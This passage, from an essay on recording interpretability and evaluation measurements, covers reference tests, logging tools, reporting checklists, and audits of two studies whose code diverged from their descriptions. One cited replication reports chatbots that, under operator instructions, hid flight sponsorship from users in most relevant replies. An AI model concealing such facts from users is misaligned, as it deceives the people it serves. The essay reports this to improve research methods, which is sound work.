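  per_example: scores.jsonl, sha256 b6f3
split:
  unit: customer
  assignment: split.csv, sha256 18cd
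metric:
  auroc: 0.912                         # all test texts together, ties count half
  interval: [0.883, 0.938]             # 95%, 2000 resamples of customers
number_format:
  model: bfloat16
  stored_activations: float32
  probe: float64
software: python 3.13.1, torch 2.9.1, transformers 5.19.0, numpy 2.3.4
hardware: one A100 80GB, batch size 16
seeds: {split: 11, resampling: 12}
```

Longer items are in separate files, and a hash identifies the version of each file that belongs to the record. The rule for choosing positions and the resulting positions are separate entries because the code may implement a correct rule incorrectly.

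A program can fill in nearly all of a protocol record, but only a person can explain what a high score means and why the threshold is set where it is.

### A reference test

A reference test is a stored input with its expected intermediate values and score. This one belongs to the invented probe, and the code has to process both texts in one batch:

| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Please refund my ticket. | The museum was closed on Monday, but the staff were friendly. |
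| Number of token ids | 6 | 14 |
| First and last id | 1 and 13 | 1 and 13 |
| Position read, counting from 0 | 5 | 13 |
| Expected norm of the activation | 41.27 ± 0.15 | 38.64 ± 0.15 |
| Expected score | 1.83 ± 0.02 | −2.10 ± 0.02 |

The ids and positions must match exactly. The two tolerances are about three times the largest difference the hypothetical researchers saw when they repeated the test on another device.

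Several mistakes would leave recognisable signs:

| Mistake | First sign |
|---|---|
| Start token added twice | Text A has 7 ids |
| Position −1 read despite padding on the right | The position for text A is 13 |
| Activation read after a normalisation with a gain of 1 | Both norms are 64 |
| Training mean not subtracted | Norms match, and both scores are off by the same amount |
| Label sign reversed | The scores are −1.83 and 2.10 |

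Dividing a vector by its root mean square makes the squares of its d entries add up to d, so its norm is √d. Here d is 4096, so the norm is 64.

The test can also reveal conventions that have no field in the record above, such as whether the software cuts off long texts or whether a small add-on network from an earlier experiment is still attached to the model. The score depends on every step in the chain, so an unrecorded step that changes the score for these texts also makes the test fail. A failure shows that something differs, and the fields help the reader find the difference.

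That works only if the difference changes the results on the chosen inputs. A single text wouldn't reveal a padding error, and both texts here are too short to reveal a truncation error. A reference test for ROME, for instance, would need a subject that is a single token at the start of the prompt. A useful set of inputs therefore includes the shortest, longest and most unusual examples the code should handle.

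A reference test checks whether code agrees with the original, not whether it is correct. If Yen had written one before finding the duplicated start token, the expected token ids would have included the duplicate, and correct code would have failed the test.

Some researchers already use such a test in their own work. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) compares the effects of ablating latents from separately trained autoencoders in a vision model. Before breaking these effects down by image patch, the code reproduces the stored activations bit for bit and the stored effects within a tolerance. A mismatch would show that the new analysis doesn't start from the same measurement as the old one.

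### What existing tools save

SAELens, a library for training and loading sparse autoencoders, stores a configuration with each autoencoder to identify its model and hook point. pyvene, which Dumas describes as a declarative framework for causal interventions, lets users write an intervention as a configuration they can save and share. These configurations help others load the same autoencoder or intervention, but the texts, tokens and metric used in a particular measurement need a separate record.

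*SAE Probes Benchmark*, a package based on a paper by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, comes closer to this. It tests how well probes work on the latents of any autoencoder that SAELens can load, and saves a JSON file of metrics and metadata for each dataset. The file's path contains the model, data setting, dataset, hook point and type of regularisation, but not the autoencoder. Two autoencoders for the same layer would get the same path, so the user has to give each one its own results folder. The package's example identifies the model as "gemma-2-2b", without a revision. The package deletes the activations after the run unless the user chooses a folder for them.

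Default settings can also hide conventions. In *lmprobe Language Model Probe Library*, the default layer setting is "middle", meaning the middle third. A 32-layer model can't be divided exactly into thirds, so the choice of layers depends on a rounding rule. The "mean" setting averages activations before the probe scores them, whereas "max" scores them first and then takes the highest score. A probe can also use one kind of pooling in training and another at inference. The listed settings don't cover the chat template or special tokens, and the examples save the probe as a pickle file, which requires compatible Python code to open.

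A shared set of names would remove some ambiguity about hook points. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) presents software from the interpretability platform Neuronpedia with 34 standard hook points for all the model architectures it supports. Its developers compared its outputs with those of other programs on more than 50 models and found several errors in the other programs' outputs. The announcement doesn't list these errors, but the comparison scripts are public. Standard names make it easier to request the same activation in two models, though the researcher still has to choose and report the token.

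Reblitz-Richardson's refusal study is the fullest example of a protocol record. Each result file lists the model, layer, token position, number of prompt pairs, time and experiment software version. One provenance file lists the seeds and standardisation settings, and a manifest links each main result to its source data by hash. A public deposit of 336 files (2.8 GB) includes each file's hash and the commit of the model that produced it. Readers can recompute the confidence intervals without running a model.

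However, the code loads the current version of each repository's default branch, not those commits. It stops if the number of layers or the width has changed, but it wouldn't detect new weights, a new tokenizer or a new chat template with the same dimensions. Anybody rerunning the study should pass the stored commit to the loading function. A script built the manifest for release, and the description doesn't make clear whether the script captured each commit during the run or looked it up later.

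### Reporting standards

Existing checklists mostly cover training and prediction. Trott's paper includes a completed general checklist for machine-learning papers, which asks for "training and test details" such as data splits, hyperparameters and the optimiser. Trott answered that the question did not apply because the study trained no model. Only papers without experiments are supposed to give that answer, and Trott did run experiments, whose results on head position depended on the formula for attention. But a question about optimisers gives a researcher little reason to describe that formula.

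REFORMS is a checklist for scientific studies that use machine learning, and the 2024 update of CLAIM is a similar checklist for medical imaging. W3C PROV is a vocabulary for describing how a digital object was produced, and the FAIR principles concern whether others can find and reuse it. These could shape the format of a protocol record, but interpretability researchers would still have to define fields such as whether a measurement was taken before or after a normalisation.

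Some proposals in interpretability are more specific. Reblitz-Richardson ends the methods paper with a checklist of details to report, including the depth of an intervention and a rule for aligning tokens between prompts. Bai and colleagues' evaluator stores the execution log with its checklist answers.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) proposes reporting how stable a finding is. A researcher repeats the method with K random seeds and calculates the average similarity between the resulting sets of features or circuits:

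stability = 1/(K(K − 1)) · Σ_{i≠j} Align(F_i, F_j)

Here F_i is the set found with seed i. The proposal lets the researcher choose the similarity measure, Align. One option is to match latents one-to-one across the two dictionaries so that their total cosine similarity is as high as possible. The result could then be the average cosine similarity or the share of pairs above some cut-off, so the record needs a separate field for the metric behind the stability score.

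None of these proposals seems to have become a standard for interpretability measurements. Even if one did, researchers could complete a checklist honestly and still describe a procedure that their code didn't follow. Two studies from model evaluation show how that can happen, and what follows when the description is the only record.

### Prompts A and B that were both C

*Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (Kozłowski, 2026) examines an earlier project by the same researcher, which compared two prompts, A and B, for getting five models to write reports on chest X-rays. The program made 60 calls to Claude, 30 labelled A and 30 labelled B, but all of them used a third prompt, C.

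The cause was how Python imports values. The module that sent requests to Claude had copied the default prompt, C, from a module of prompts when it loaded. The main program later replaced the prompt in the original module with A or B, but the requests still used the copy of C. The file names, progress messages and analysis columns contained A and B, so the data looked like a balanced experiment. Any difference between the two Claude conditions was variation between runs of the same prompt.

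A rerun would have sent C again. A record that copied the prompt from the file defining A would have contained a prompt the program never sent. Kozłowski recommends hashing the prompt in the request, after all templates and substitutions have been applied, and stopping if two conditions that should have different prompts produce the same hash. Checking one call per condition would have been enough to catch the error.

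The audit found other differences between labels and data. Two output files were empty although the log marked them as successful. The analysis also deleted missing values separately for each of ten conditions and then cut all the lists to the same length, so results for different findings or patients ended up in the same row. Matching them by case and finding raised the main test statistic from 154.73 to 182.29. Kozłowski still withdrew the benchmark's conclusions, because correcting the calculation couldn't make up for a comparison that was never run.

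This is one small project, audited by the person who built it. The program hadn't saved its requests, so the finding about prompt C is an inference from the code, though a strong one. The proposed controls passed 36 tests on invented or summary data, and nobody has yet tried the complete set on a new study.

### A written description without its code

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, tried to reproduce a study of chatbots whose operator tells them to favour sponsored flights. They copied the original paper's prompts but wrote their own program from its description. One measure was how often the chatbot hid the sponsorship from the user, as judged by a second language model. Their first version gave 3%, whereas the original paper had reported about 96%.

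The judge had read the chatbot's private reasoning as well as its answer. The reasoning often repeated the heading "Sponsoring Partners" from the instructions, so the judge counted the sponsorship as disclosed, although the user would never have seen the reasoning. The description didn't specify which part of the output the judge should read.

The judge's length limit caused another error. The limit was 64 tokens, and a judge that reasons before answering used them all on reasoning and returned no answer. The program labelled every such trial "unclear", so the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7% instead of about 65%. Maier and colleagues raised the limit to 1,024 tokens.

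After these corrections, the chatbots hid the sponsorship in 72% of replies that mentioned the sponsored flight across ten open models and 69% across two OpenAI models, still well below 96%. Most of the models differ from those in the original study, so the remaining gap may not come from an error. The number of replies that mention the flight also matters. GPT-3.5 Turbo mentioned it in only 11 of 100 trials, so its 55% rate represents six replies.

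Maier and colleagues noticed the errors because they could compare their results with published numbers. If the original study had included one example of the judge's exact input and its output, they could have found the wrong input before running any trials.

### Records written by the code that ran

Both studies suggest that the measurement program should write the record as it runs. A person who describes the procedure afterwards tends to describe what they planned to do and leave out choices they didn't notice making. Tsatsos, for example, looked up the runtime's library version only after the experiments.

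Automatic logging isn't enough, because a program also wrote Kozłowski's wrong labels. The logging program must record each value where it takes effect. For token ids, that means recording the array passed to the model, not the tokenizer's settings. For an activation, it means recording the name of the module that returned it and its shape on arrival. Library versions should come from the running process.

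### Cost, stale records and false assurance

Most of a protocol record takes little storage. The token ids of 500 texts with 100 tokens each take up about 200 kilobytes at four bytes per id, and one activation per text takes about 8 megabytes at a width of 4,096. Storing every token's activation at all 32 layers would take about 26 gigabytes, but a reference test needs only a few vectors. The time needed to write the logging code is a bigger obstacle than storage. A laboratory can reuse that code, and Kozłowski argues that a small project can manage with a spreadsheet of planned calls and Python's standard hashing functions.

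Privacy and size limits can still prevent parts of a record from being published. Kozłowski couldn't release the patient data. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026), a study of how models handle equivalent ways of writing a number, left out its full response transcripts and tokenizer maps because they exceeded an archive's size limit. A published hash lets anyone who obtains such a file confirm that it is the right one, but other readers can't inspect it.

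Records can also go out of date. After Kozłowski corrected the manuscript, the public archive still contained old model names and results. One remedy is to generate the paper from the records. In *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a set of studies around a language model tuned for questions about longevity, every number in the text comes from a saved result file. A separate script rereads the files, recalculates the verdicts and rejects any number typed by hand. This keeps the paper consistent with its files, but the repository isn't public, so readers can't run the check. Reblitz-Richardson uses a ledger that keeps withdrawn numbers next to their replacements, such as 3.05 next to 0.9999, so that an old value doesn't return in a later draft.

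False assurance is harder to prevent, because a precise entry can suggest more control than the researcher had. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), a study of how models respond to harmful requests with images attached, set a seed of 42 wherever the interface accepted one. It reports that none of the three hosted providers used the seed. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, the hash for a Mistral model covers only one of its weight files, and a label makes that clear. Without these notes, readers would probably have assumed that the seed fixed the outputs and the hash covered the whole model. A record should therefore allow entries such as "set but ignored", "covers one file" and "unknown".

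*Before the Choice* points out that its hashes confirm which files the researchers used but don't verify the procedures. If two teams had both run Yen's original pipeline, the hashes of their token ids would have matched even though both had the extra start token. A record should therefore also print the first few ids of at least one example, so that a reader can see the duplicate.
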